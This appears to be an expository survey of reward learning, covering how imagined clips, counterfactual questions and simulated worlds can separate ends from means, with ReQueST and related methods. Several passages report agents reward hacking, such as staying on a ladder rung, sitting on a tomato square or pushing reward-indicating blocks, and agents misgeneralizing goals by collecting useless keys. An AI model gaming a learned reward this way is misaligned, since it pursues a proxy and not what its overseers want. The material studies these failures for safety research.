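# Imagined situations and synthesized trajectories as substitutes for real changes of environment in reward learning

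## What problem are imagined situations meant to solve?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants and express it in a form a machine can pursue. It uses evidence from what the person does or how they judge what someone else does. That evidence is often ambiguous, because people want some things for their own sake and others only as a means to something else, and a single action can serve either kind of want. Researchers can often find out which kind it was by changing the person's circumstances and observing them again. When researchers can't change the circumstances, they use imagined ones instead, by showing people invented videos to judge, asking them "what if" questions, or letting them act in a simulated world.

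Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an AI assistant that learns a woman's tastes from her choices. The woman, Alice, chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she likes them, the assistant should cook them more often; if she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is consistent with both explanations, and seeing her repeat it would not show the assistant which is correct.

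### Ends, means and the numbers that stand for them

A *final goal* is something a person wants for its own sake. An *instrumental step* is something a person wants only because it leads to something else they want. Philosophers look for the line between them by asking "why?" until the answers run out. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), someone asks why it is good to help others in need, hears that it is good for needs to be met, asks why that is good, hears that it brings people pleasure, and asks again. Somewhere the answer has to be "it just is", and whatever stands at that point is good in its own right. (The entry is about what is good, not about what anybody wants, but wants form chains in much the same way.)

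A person can want something both for its own sake and for what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. So the useful question is usually how much the person would still want the thing if it no longer led to anything else.

Working on that question with a computer requires expressing it in numbers. An *agent* is anything that acts, whether a person or a program. An *environment* consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the *dynamics*, the rules that determine what state follows each action. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one walk through a building. A short piece of a trajectory is a *segment*, or a *clip* when people watch it as video. A *reward function* gives states or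 actions numerical scores meant to represent what someone wants.

Mathematicians call an environment together with a reward function a Markov decision process. In the notation of Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Only final goals need to appear in r, because an agent that maximizes the whole sum will take instrumental steps anyway to get the later rewards they lead to.

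Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function r and searches for behaviour that scores well. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from behaviour and searches for an r under which that behaviour makes sense. Economists use a very similar method called dynamic discrete choice. Inverse reinforcement learning works at scale. Rawat and Rust report that one team used it to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, improving the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

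The advantage of learning a reward function over copying behaviour is that the reward function should carry over to an environment with different dynamics, whereas copied behaviour suits only the environment it came from. However, the reward function carries over only if it captures the goals of the behaviour without the means used to reach them.

### The key and the door

An agent wants a treasure behind a locked door. It must first fetch a key, and the route through the key to the treasure takes 8 steps, each with a reward of −1. Staying put has a reward of 0. An observer watches the agent fetch the key, unlock the door and take the treasure, and considers two accounts of what it wants. In account A, the treasure is worth 10 and the key is worth 0, so the key is only a means of reaching the treasure. In account B, the treasure is still worth 10, but the key is also worth 5 in itself. Later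 rewards are not discounted, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Situation and route | Steps | Total on account A | Total on account B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked, through the key | 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 |
| Door open, through the key | 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 |
| Door open, straight to the treasure | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

With the door locked, the trip beats staying put on both accounts, so both predict the same walk, and observing more such walks would not help tell them apart. If someone props the door open, the predictions differ. On account A the agent skips the key, because 6 beats 2, while on account B it still makes the detour, because 7 beats 6. Opening the door changes the dynamics but not what the agent wants. A keyless agent that steps into the doorway now passes through instead of staying where it was.

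Suppose the key itself is worth k to the agent. With the door locked, the trip is worth 2 + k, so an agent that makes it reveals only that k is above −2. With the door open, the detour is better when 2 + k is more than 6, so the observer learns whether k is above or below 4, which is enough to tell A from B. An agent that skips the key may still value it, since an agent with k = 3 would skip it too. To detect that agent, the experimenter would have to move the key until the detour added only one or two steps. In general, the agent fetches the key when k exceeds the number of extra steps, so an experimenter can estimate k as closely as they like by varying the detour.

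This also happens in machine learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and rewarded it only for opening chests. Because keys were scarce, collecting every key was a good strategy. When they moved the program to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts levels of the same game by how well they distinguish an agent that values keys for themselves from one that does not. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests distinguish the two, while most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely do.

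The mistake also occurs when the reward function is learned from human judgments. Marklund and colleagues point to an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top rung, a step toward the key, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a program had to water all the tomatoes in a small grid. It learned from a large set of human-style preferences that being on a tomato square was good, and it stayed on one, a problem that more data did not fix.

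### How much can a change of environment reveal?

The standard result comes from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), which first splits the ambiguity into two parts.

*Representational unidentifiability* arises because the same preferences can be expressed in different units. If the rewards for the treasure and the key and the penalty for each step all double, the agent takes the same routes as before, so no behaviour in any environment could reveal which numbers are the true ones. In the setting Amin and Singh study, where the agent collects reward for ever, adding the same amount to every state makes no difference either. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They also include the case of an agent indifferent to everything, which might do anything at all, so total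 indifference fits whatever an observer sees. They reasonably regard all this as superficial, since the choice of units misleads nobody about what Alice wants.

*Experimental unidentifiability* is the key-and-door problem, in which two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment at hand but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. Another environment can remove this ambiguity. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter with complete freedom over the dynamics can find every state's reward to within an error ε using a number of environments that grows only as log(d/ε). Here d is the number of states, and rewards are rescaled so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1.

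The procedure is a knockout tournament followed by a series of gambles. The experimenter pairs off the states and builds an environment in which the agent, in either state of a pair, can stay there or cross to the other. Its choice shows which of the two it values more. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the field, and about log₂ d rounds find the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst. Then, in every remaining state, the experimenter lets the agent choose between staying for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, taking the gamble shows that the agent values its current state at no more than 1 − α, and staying shows that it values it at no less. The experimenter adjusts α so that each answer halves the range of possible values, for all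 the states in parallel. Varying α measures the value of a state, as varying the length of the detour did for the key. With 100 states and an error of one hundredth, the procedure takes about twenty environments, with about seven for each tournament and seven for the gambles.

Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to imagine an experimenter with that much power, so they also simulated a weaker one, who can only put up walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square gave the agent a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. With the best method that used a single maze, the estimate of at least one square's reward was off by more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible, the largest error was 0.27. With random mazes it was 0.97 at best, so the choice of environments matters as well as their number.

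These figures depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that the experimenter sees the agent's whole *policy*, meaning the action it would take in every state, including states it never enters. Amin and Singh concede that this is too strong in many settings, where an observer sees only trajectories. The second is that the agent behaves optimally, taking an action that is best for it in each environment. Without this assumption, the experimenter can't infer the agent's type from what it does when the door is open, because an agent of type A that fetches the key out of habit looks exactly like an agent of type B.

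In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a close variant of the key-and-door test on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model moved through a grid towards a goal square specified in the prompt. When a locked door stood in the way, it collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. In a grid with two equally short paths, one of them with a useless key on it, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. An observer who assumed optimal behaviour would have to conclude from the runs with a detour that keys were among the model's final goals. The researchers instead suspect an association from training, since keys tend to mean progress in games. Strict optimality also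 cannot explain an agent that sometimes fetches the key and sometimes skips it in the same maze, unless the two routes are equally good.

Many researchers therefore use a softer model, in which people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that under such a model two suitably different environments are typically enough. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that the link between what people want and what they do is far more complicated than any of the standard models. Real variation, meaning an actual change in someone's environment followed by a fresh look at their behaviour, is strong but indirect evidence about their final goals.

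### Why not just open the door?

Imagined situations are often used because nobody can make the real change. To test whether Alice eats vegetables for her health, for example, somebody would have to make vegetables stop being healthy or wait until her health no longer depends on her diet, which may never happen.

In other cases the environment could be changed, but nobody should change it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of the trolley problem, in which a train is heading for people on its track and someone can divert it towards people on another. One value system says to harm as few people as possible, while another forbids harming someone by diverting the train. They disagree only when there are people on both tracks and more of them on the current one. Such cases almost never arise, so an observer might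 never learn which system a driver holds, and staging one would put lives at risk. Less dramatic versions of this problem come up often with cars and robots, because the states whose scores matter most are the dangerous ones. A designer wants to know how bad those states are before any machine enters them.

Changing a real environment can also be expensive. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Rawat and Rust note that the rate has varied so little that there is hardly any historical evidence of what Danes would do under a lower one, and cutting the tax to find out would mean experimenting on a national economy. Observing an agent can be expensive even in the laboratory. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that expert demonstrations are expensive and that only a fixed set of dynamics is available.

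### Three substitutes

Suppose, then, that the door has to stay locked, and the agent is a person whose feelings about keys are in doubt.

A researcher can show the person an invented clip in which the door is open, but a figure walks past it to pick up the key before coming back for the treasure. The person scores the clip or says whether they prefer it to one in which the figure walks straight in. The clip is generated by a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what follows each action. It shows a *synthesized trajectory*, which is one that nobody has carried out in the real environment. Reddy and colleagues built a system that generates such trajectories and selects the ones predicted to be most informative.

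A researcher can also ask someone a *counterfactual question*, which is about what they would want or do if a stated fact were different, such as "If the door were open, would you still want the key?" This needs no simulator, because the person imagines the scene. The technique predates machine learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed in 1903 to find out what is good in itself by considering which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation". Imagining a thing this way removes everything it could lead to, so we can judge whether it still has any value.

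The researcher can also simulate the building with the door open and let the person walk through it using a controller. This method comes closest to real variation in the environment because the person acts instead of giving an opinion.

A simulation of a person is different from a simulation in which a person acts, though the two are easy to confuse. Economists simulated people to study the Danish car tax. They inferred what car owners want from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what those owners would do under other rates. Rawat and Rust compare this to crash testing. The method is useful when the inferred preferences are right, but it cannot show whether they are. A simulated agent whose reward function values keys will fetch keys in every simulated building, even if the person it models doesn't want them.

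Each substitute has a drawback. A person who judges a clip does not act, and may be rating how well the figure in it is doing instead of how much they themselves want what it gets. A person who answers a question about an imagined situation has to imagine the new dynamics correctly and also know what they want. A person in a simulated building does act, but only for simulated treasure.

An observer can misjudge what an agent values when the agent only imagines the effort of acting. In the key example, the agent with k = 3 skips the key when the door is open because the detour takes 4 extra steps, a penalty of 4. Suppose that in imagination each step feels half as tiring, while the key and the treasure seem as attractive as ever. The penalty for the detour is now 2 and the key is still worth 3, so the agent reports that it would fetch the key. An observer who takes this report at face value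 and assumes the real penalty of 4 will infer that k is above 4 and classify the agent under B. The reverse error is just as possible. A person who underrates how much they enjoy keys will say they would walk straight in, but will fetch a key when the door is really open.

The question is whether invented clips, counterfactual questions and simulated worlds separate ends from means as well as real changes of environment do. One test is to find people whose circumstances later changed in the way they had been asked to imagine, and check whether their behaviour after the change supports the same account of their goals as their earlier answers did.

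## How does a system invent trajectories and learn from people's labels?

Of the three substitutes, the invented clip needs the most complex system, because a program has to decide what to show, draw it and learn from the reply. Reddy and colleagues built ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", to do this. Several later methods extend it or try to avoid its drawbacks.

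ReQueST was designed for safety, not to tell means from ends. A common way to learn from human feedback is to let a half-trained agent act and then have a person judge what it did. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, point out that the agent then has to visit an unsafe state before anyone can give feedback on it. A robot, for example, would have to drive into a ditch to learn about ditches. With ReQueST, those mistakes happen in a simulator. The agent enters the real environment only when the person is satisfied with the *reward model*, the learned estimate of what they want.

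### From recordings to a plan

The procedure has six steps.

1. Learn a world model. The system starts from recordings of states and actions with no scores attached, such as random behaviour or safe demonstrations by an expert. From these it learns which states an episode tends to start in and which state tends to follow each action.
2. Synthesize a query. Inside the world model, the system searches for a trajectory that would be informative to ask about, and turns it into a clip.
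3. Collect labels. The person goes through the clip and marks every transition as good, neutral or unsafe. A transition is one state, the action taken there and the state that follows.
4. Retrain. The system adds the labels to its data and retrains an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that all do the same job. Each network predicts how the person would label any given transition. The system converts labels into fixed rewards and averages the predictions.
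5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied.
6. Plan. In the real environment, the agent uses the world model to try out many sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the beginning of it and plans again. Engineers call this *model-predictive control*. It lets the agent foresee a crash where a trial-and-error learner would have to experience one.

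When the states are images, one network in the world model compresses each frame into a short list of numbers. Another predicts the next list, rather than the next frame's pixels, from the current list and the action. To show a clip to a person, the system expands the lists back into pictures. The recordings limit what these pictures can show. If no recorded car ever left the road, the model has little basis for drawing what happens on the grass.

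Labelling every transition is hard work. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, object to this burden and ask only which of two whole trajectories the person prefers. A comparison is easier to make but gives much less information, at most one bit, and it does not show which part of the preferred trajectory made the person choose it. If someone prefers a trajectory that collects the key and reaches the treasure over one that leads nowhere, their choice does not show whether they valued collecting the key. A separate label on the moment when the figure picks up the key at least addresses that question.

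The person also has to wait while the system computes new clips. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, and argue that the computation scales badly to tasks that need long clips. They instead have the person play inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, and the system cuts its clips from that play.

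### Choosing what to ask about

ReQueST's queries come from one formula. The system looks for the trajectory τ that makes this sum as large as possible:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) scores how informative the person's labels on τ would be. p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the world model, calculated by multiplying the probability of the starting state by the probability of each later state given the previous state and action. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each implausible step lowers the total. A step with zero probability under the world model makes log p(τ) minus infinity. The constant λ sets the weight of realism relative to informativeness, so higher values give more realistic but less informative trajectories.

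Ideally, J would measure how much the labels would eventually improve the agent's performance. Computing that would require imagining every possible set of answers to every possible clip, retraining the reward model on each set and planning with each retrained model. Reddy and colleagues instead use four substitutes that are easier to compute, each of which produces a different type of clip. Because the world model and the reward model are both neural networks, the system can calculate how a small change to a trajectory would change the score. It starts with a rough trajectory and adjusts it step by step to improve the score.

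The uncertainty score looks for transitions on which the networks in the ensemble disagree. If pᵢ stands for the probabilities that network i gives to the possible labels, and p̄ for the average over all m networks, then

Jᵤ(τ) = the average, over the transitions in τ, of (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and is zero when they match. Suppose two networks predict only whether a state is unsafe. If both put the chance at 50%, each matches the average and the score is 0. If one says 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but the score is about 0.37. The formula therefore gives low scores to transitions where the networks are all uncertain in the same way, and higher scores to those where a label would be evidence against at least one network. This helps find gaps in the training data that the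 networks have filled in differently, but not mistakes they all share.

Some shared mistakes come to light when the system simply goes for the highest predicted reward:

J₊(τ) = Σ r̂(s, a, s′)

Here r̂ is the ensemble's average prediction for a transition from state s to state s′ by action a, and the sum runs over the whole trajectory. The clip shows what a very good planner would do if the reward model were right. If the person marks it neutral or unsafe, they have found something the model overrates before any agent could exploit the error. Researchers call such exploitation *reward hacking*. One example is the agent in Montezuma's Revenge that stayed on the top rung of the ladder. Given that reward function, this formula should produce a clip of a figure standing on a ladder indefinitely, and a person would quickly see that nothing good was happening.

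Reversing the sign of the objective, J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ), produces clips of whatever the reward model rates worst. These clips reveal states the model underrates, an error that is harder to notice in ordinary use because an agent that plans with the model avoids those states. They also provide examples of states that really are unsafe, and the reward model needs these examples to learn where the danger begins.

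The last score ignores predicted rewards altogether and favours clips unlike any that the person has already labelled:

Jₙ(τ) = −(1/|D|) Σ exp(−d(τ, τ′))

D is the set of labelled trajectories, |D| is their number, the sum is over every τ′ in D, and d is the distance between two trajectories. Each labelled trajectory adds −1 to the sum if the new one repeats it exactly, and almost nothing if the new one is far from it. This score catches errors that the other scores would miss, where the networks all agree on an unremarkable prediction and are all wrong.

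In the video game Car Racing, the four formulas produced recognizably different driving. Leike and Reddy describe an uncertainty clip in which the car moves to the edge of the road and slows down, a high-reward clip in which it follows the road round a bend, and a low-reward clip in which it leaves the road as fast as it can. In the novelty clip the car stands still, presumably because it had rarely done so before. The most useful formula varied with the task and with how many labels the system already had.

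Researchers were composing questions, rather than picking them from a stock of recordings, before ReQueST. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, synthesized pairs of driving trajectories that obeyed the dynamics and asked people which they preferred. They chose each pair to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that this criterion can select two identical trajectories. If the system assumes that people choose at random between equally good options, either answer appears to eliminate half the candidates, although it carries no information. Scoring pairs by expected information gain solves this. More recently, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, avoid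 both pairs that are nearly identical and pairs so different that a person has no common basis for comparing them.

### Three tests without people

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a simple navigation task and Car Racing. In the main comparisons, episodes started from different states in the test environment than in the training environment. The baselines, adapted from earlier work, collected labels on behaviour in the training environment. In one, the agent acted at random, and in the other it pursued whatever the current reward model rated highly.

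The digit task hardly involves trajectories, since the system only has to name the digit in an image and each query is a single picture. The training environment contained some of the ten digits and the test environment contained the others. ReQueST had an advantage because it could generate digits missing from the training environment and request labels for them. But it could do this only because Reddy and colleagues had trained its image generator on all ten digits. The task shows that choosing the right pictures to label helps when the generator already covers the test cases.

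In the navigation task, a point moves around a square that contains a goal region and a trap. It starts in the lower left corner, near the goal, during training, and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during the test. An agent that learns only from its own training runs finds the goal almost at once and has no reason to explore further, so nobody labels the trap. ReQueST generated positions all over the square, including some in the trap, and its reward model reproduced the outlines of both regions.

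| Test in the navigation task | ReQueST | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | about 60–80% of runs | 0% |
| Crashes into the trap | falls from about 90% to 0% as labels accumulate | about 70–90% |

Leike and Reddy report that ReQueST's reward model detected the trap accurately enough for the agent to avoid it completely, even though the agent had not visited it during training.

The set-up favored the system, however. The researchers wrote the dynamics of the navigation task into the program, so the system did not have to learn them. They set λ to zero, so realism did not affect the choice of queries. Each query was a single transition, too short for a viewer to recognize as a clip. The task is a good test of how the system chooses queries, but it does not test learned simulators.

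Car Racing is a better test of the whole method, because the system had to learn a world model from images and use it to synthesize driving trajectories. The car earns reward by reaching new patches of road and loses it by going onto the grass. In Leike and Reddy's charts, the agent trained with ReQueST reached a reward of nearly 1,700, while the baselines stayed under 1,000.

The size of these advantages depends on test episodes starting differently from training episodes. When both began in the same way, Reddy and colleagues found no gain from inventing trajectories. This makes sense because, if an agent's ordinary behaviour already takes it through the states that will matter later, a person can label that behaviour instead. The simulator then adds only extra work and perhaps some safety.

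These tests also involved no people. According to the notes that accompany the published code, *ReQueST*, all the labels came from a "synthetic oracle", a program that looked up the true reward and reported it. A human labeller might misread a blurred frame, get bored, or mark a step as good merely because it led somewhere good, but the program did none of these things. The 0% crash rate therefore means that the system asked about the right states, but it can't show whether people judge invented clips well. Researchers had to test that later with human labellers.

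This limitation is especially serious for the problem of means and ends. The labels in these tests were copied from the true reward function, so they necessarily referred to final goals. A step that was useful but worthless in itself could never be labeled "good", which means the labels could not introduce the confusion that makes Alice's vegetables hard to interpret.

### The door stays locked

ReQueST's clips differ in where the figure starts and what it does, but they share the same dynamics because a single world model generates them all. The test environments also follow the same rules as the training environments. In the building with the key and the treasure, ReQueST could put the figure in any room and have it walk anywhere, but the door would stay locked.

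This limitation is less serious because a new starting state can sometimes serve the same purpose as an open door. Suppose the figure starts on the treasure's side of the locked door, two steps from the treasure, and fetching a nearby key would add four steps to the trip. The figure no longer needs the key. Or suppose the treasure is gone and a key lies three steps away. In both cases, the figure should ignore the key on account A, where it is only a means to the treasure, but fetch it on account B, where it is worth 5 in itself.

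Some differences still cannot be detected from any starting state. Under account C, the key is worth nothing in itself, but walking in without one is worth −5. Someone who regards a key as permission to enter might feel this way. The table compares the totals for the chosen course and the alternative, again with a treasure worth 10 and a reward of −1 for each step.

| Situation | What has changed | Account A | Account B | Account C |
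|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked, start outside | Nothing | Fetches key (2 against 0) | Fetches key (7 against 0) | Fetches key (2 against 0) |
| Start beyond the door, key out of the way | Starting state | Skips key (8 against 4) | Fetches key (9 against 8) | Skips key (8 against 4) |
| No treasure, key three steps away | Starting state | Skips key (0 against −3) | Fetches key (2 against 0) | Skips key (0 against −3) |
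| Door open, start outside | Dynamics | Skips key (6 against 2) | Fetches key (7 against 6) | Fetches key (2 against 1) |

Either of the new starting states distinguishes A from B, but no starting state can distinguish A from C, because they disagree only about a step that nobody can take while the door is locked. Even an observer who had seen every possible clip of the locked building could not tell A from C. If the observer chose A because it is simpler and someone then opened the door, the observer's prediction would be wrong for a person of type C.

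Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even with unlimited comparisons between all the trajectory fragments possible in an environment, the rewards of impossible transitions can take any value. The same applies to labels on single transitions, provided the clips obey the dynamics. ReQueST's formula ensures that they do whenever λ is above zero, since a clip of someone stepping through a locked door has a log p(τ) of minus infinity. With λ at zero, the system might well produce such a clip, but the viewer would be judging a figure passing through solid wood, not a building where the door is open. A neural network will still output a reward for entering without a key, but that number depends on how the network happens to extrapolate rather than on the person's judgement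 of that case.

The line between a starting state and a rule depends partly on how a designer describes the environment. If the description of each state includes whether the door is open, an open door is just another possible starting state, and the dynamics need not change. The world model still has to predict what happens from that state. If the door opens only for people with keys, the recordings show no one walking through it without one, so the model would have to extrapolate. Changing the description helps even less with Alice, because vegetables affect her health through the workings of her body. No starting state turns those off, except one in which her health is already beyond recovery.

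ReQueST asks people for labels instead of predictions of what the figure would do, so the original clip can be enough to tell A from B. A person who labels each transition strictly by what they want for its own sake will mark picking up the key as neutral under A and good under B. Changing the starting state helps when people label less strictly. If the treasure is behind a locked door, they might label picking up the key "good" only because it helps the figure reach the treasure. In a building without a treasure, that reason is gone, so the same label is much better evidence that the person wants the key itself. Even strict labels are coarse, because a key worth 3 and a key worth 5 would both be labeled good, although only the key worth 5 justifies a four-step detour.

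### Clips that target a particular confusion

Being able to invent any state is not enough if the system doesn't know which explanations it is trying to tell apart. In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) gave an agent a single demonstration in which someone arranged a few shapes. If a triangle ended up between a circle and a square, the goal might have been to put it between them, close to both, or just to the left or right of one of them. A simulated user then judged further arrangements. An adapted version of ReQueST failed to learn a reward function that generalized on any of eight such tasks.

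The researchers' own method succeeded by proposing a specific alternative hypothesis about the goal, for example that the square doesn't matter. It then constructed an arrangement that scored high under the new hypothesis and low under the old one, and asked a person whether it was acceptable. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the method had some built-in assumptions about space, such as that a relationship between two objects might survive rotation, and the researchers adapted ReQueST themselves. Still, the result fits the weakness of the uncertainty score. If every member of an ensemble has learned that the square matters, they will not disagree about it, so the score will not lead the system to try moving the square away. The method only had to change positions here, because the goals concerned only positions.

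Another approach starts from a trajectory that the person liked and edits it. *PRIMT* (2025) uses foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, to generate counterfactual versions that differ from the original in as few steps as possible. If the preference flips, the method attributes it to the edited steps. This is a sensible way to find what matters, but it can fail when later steps depend on the edited ones, as with a locked door. If the edit removes picking up the key, the figure stops at the door and never gets the treasure. The person will then like the edited version less on both account A and account B, and the method could wrongly credit the key. To remove the key and leave everything else in place, the edit has to open the door too.

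*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varies the environment as well as the trajectories. The system keeps a range of candidate reward functions and samples several that differ widely. For each one, it plans the trajectory that would be best if that candidate were true. It then finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison would give the most information about which candidate is right. An outer search varies the wind in a moon-landing game, the position of objects on a table or the surface of the roads that a delivery robot uses, and keeps the environment that yields the most informative pair.

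In the building with the locked door, such a system would find that the best walk is the same under account A and account B, so comparing the two would be pointless. If it could also vary the lock, its search should favour the open door, because the best walks would then differ.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED on ten simulated users with different tastes. The correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 in the landing game, 0.979 on the table and 0.906 on the roads. A baseline that stayed in one environment and followed its current best guess levelled off at around 0.6. Without the search over environments, CRED ended up less accurate or took longer to learn. This is good evidence that a fixed environment limits what can be learned from a question. Not all of the changes of environment affect the dynamics in the narrow sense. Stronger wind alters what follows each action,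 whereas moving a laptop to the other side of the table is closer to a new starting state. The simulated users also valued features such as landing speed and type of road in themselves, and none of the tasks contained something, such as a key, that a user would favour only because of what it led to.

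## What happens when real people judge clips from an imperfect simulator?

The program that labelled ReQueST's clips always had access to the correct answers, whereas a person has to judge from video generated by a world model that makes mistakes. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to try the method in a 3D world, with people supplying both the recordings and the judgments.

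### Apples and a cliff edge

The arena used by Rahtz and colleagues has two apples in the open and a third behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent sees the arena in first person and eats an apple by moving close to it. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. The other version has two red blocks, and the distance between them indicates the agent's reward, so an agent that pushes them apart can keep receiving a high reward for the rest of the episode without eating anything. Rahtz and colleagues counted every fall and every contact with a block as unsafe.

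Twenty contractors each spent eight hours moving around the arena, with instructions to explore it thoroughly and stay out of danger. These 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 recordings for training the world model. Judging clips took only 10 hours. One contractor spent eight hours on 500 clips of random movement. In a second round, one contractor spent two hours on 200 clips that the system had synthesized to score very high or very low under its first reward model. The contractor judged each clip by drawing a *reward sketch*, a curve that rises and falls with how well the agent is doing at each moment, rather than choosing among ReQueST's three labels. Here, doing well mainly meant being close to an apple.

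The finished agent, helped by a hand-written bonus for eating, ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off the edge in about half of its test episodes. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with access to the true rewards, ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned to keep away from the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than that, all of them slips by contractors making recordings. The researchers then threw out every recording in which someone went over the edge and repeated the whole process with new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. In the arena with the blocks, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning mostly learned to push the blocks around, and only the ReQueST agent could do the task.

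This is good evidence that people can use invented clips to teach a machine about a danger it has never encountered, but much weaker evidence about what people want. The contractors followed written rules about what to reward, so their sketches conveyed the researchers' goal and revealed nothing about the contractors' own goals. Only one contractor sketched in each round, so we can't tell how much the result depends on who does the judging.

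The kind of judgment mattered. When the researchers went back to the labels "good", "neutral" and "unsafe", the agent ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating anything, so the reward model had almost no examples of success to learn from.

### What is a half-drawn apple worth?

The world model's pictures were small and often poor. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved. In long clips the scene sometimes broke up into patches of colour. If the red blocks were out of sight in the first frame, the world model put them in arbitrary places, so the researchers had to start the agent where it could see the blocks.

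The contractors were told to draw a zero if a clip was too blurry to follow. If they weren't sure that an apple was there, they were to treat it as absent, and if an apple vanished and came back, they were to treat it as a new one. These rules are sensible, but they cause faults in the picture to be recorded as judgments of value. Staring at a blank wall also scores zero, so the reward model can't distinguish a clip that is worth nothing from one that was too blurry to judge.

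The agent then encounters the same pictures, because it plans by simulating outcomes in the same world model. Rahtz and colleagues found that the predicted reward rose and fell as apples flickered. In one episode the agent turned away from a visible apple. The researchers checked the plans it had rejected and found that it had considered going to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to the apple.

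The researchers mostly blame the world model for such failures, and the amounts of data support this. Performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches, while a world model trained on 100,000 recordings still had some of the same visual faults. But they couldn't rule out that people are bad at drawing consistent curves. The task was also dull, and some contractors stood still for much of a recording. The researchers repeatedly looked for sketches that fitted badly with the rest and corrected them, until they found no more errors, so the final result relies on edited human judgments.

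The researchers also chose their reward model's settings by testing how well the agent did in the actual arena, because accuracy on held-out sketches predicted its behaviour poorly. Anyone who uses invented clips because the real environment is too dangerous can't run that test.

### Should a clip be realistic or informative?

Rahtz and colleagues' system searched only over the agent's actions, and the world model generated what followed, so every clip followed the model's dynamics. Reddy and colleagues had earlier compared this approach, which they write as λ = ∞, with looser ones. At λ = 0, the loosest, the search can choose every state in the clip freely, even if one could not lead to the next.

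The best value of λ differed between tasks. For handwritten digits, an intermediate value worked best, allowing somewhat unrealistic images that helped with the unfamiliar test digits. In the navigation task, λ = 0 did better than λ = ∞, but this is little evidence about the best setting because the researchers tried only those two extremes. They had also built the task as a check that λ = ∞ was bound to fail, since no single step from the start could reach the trap.

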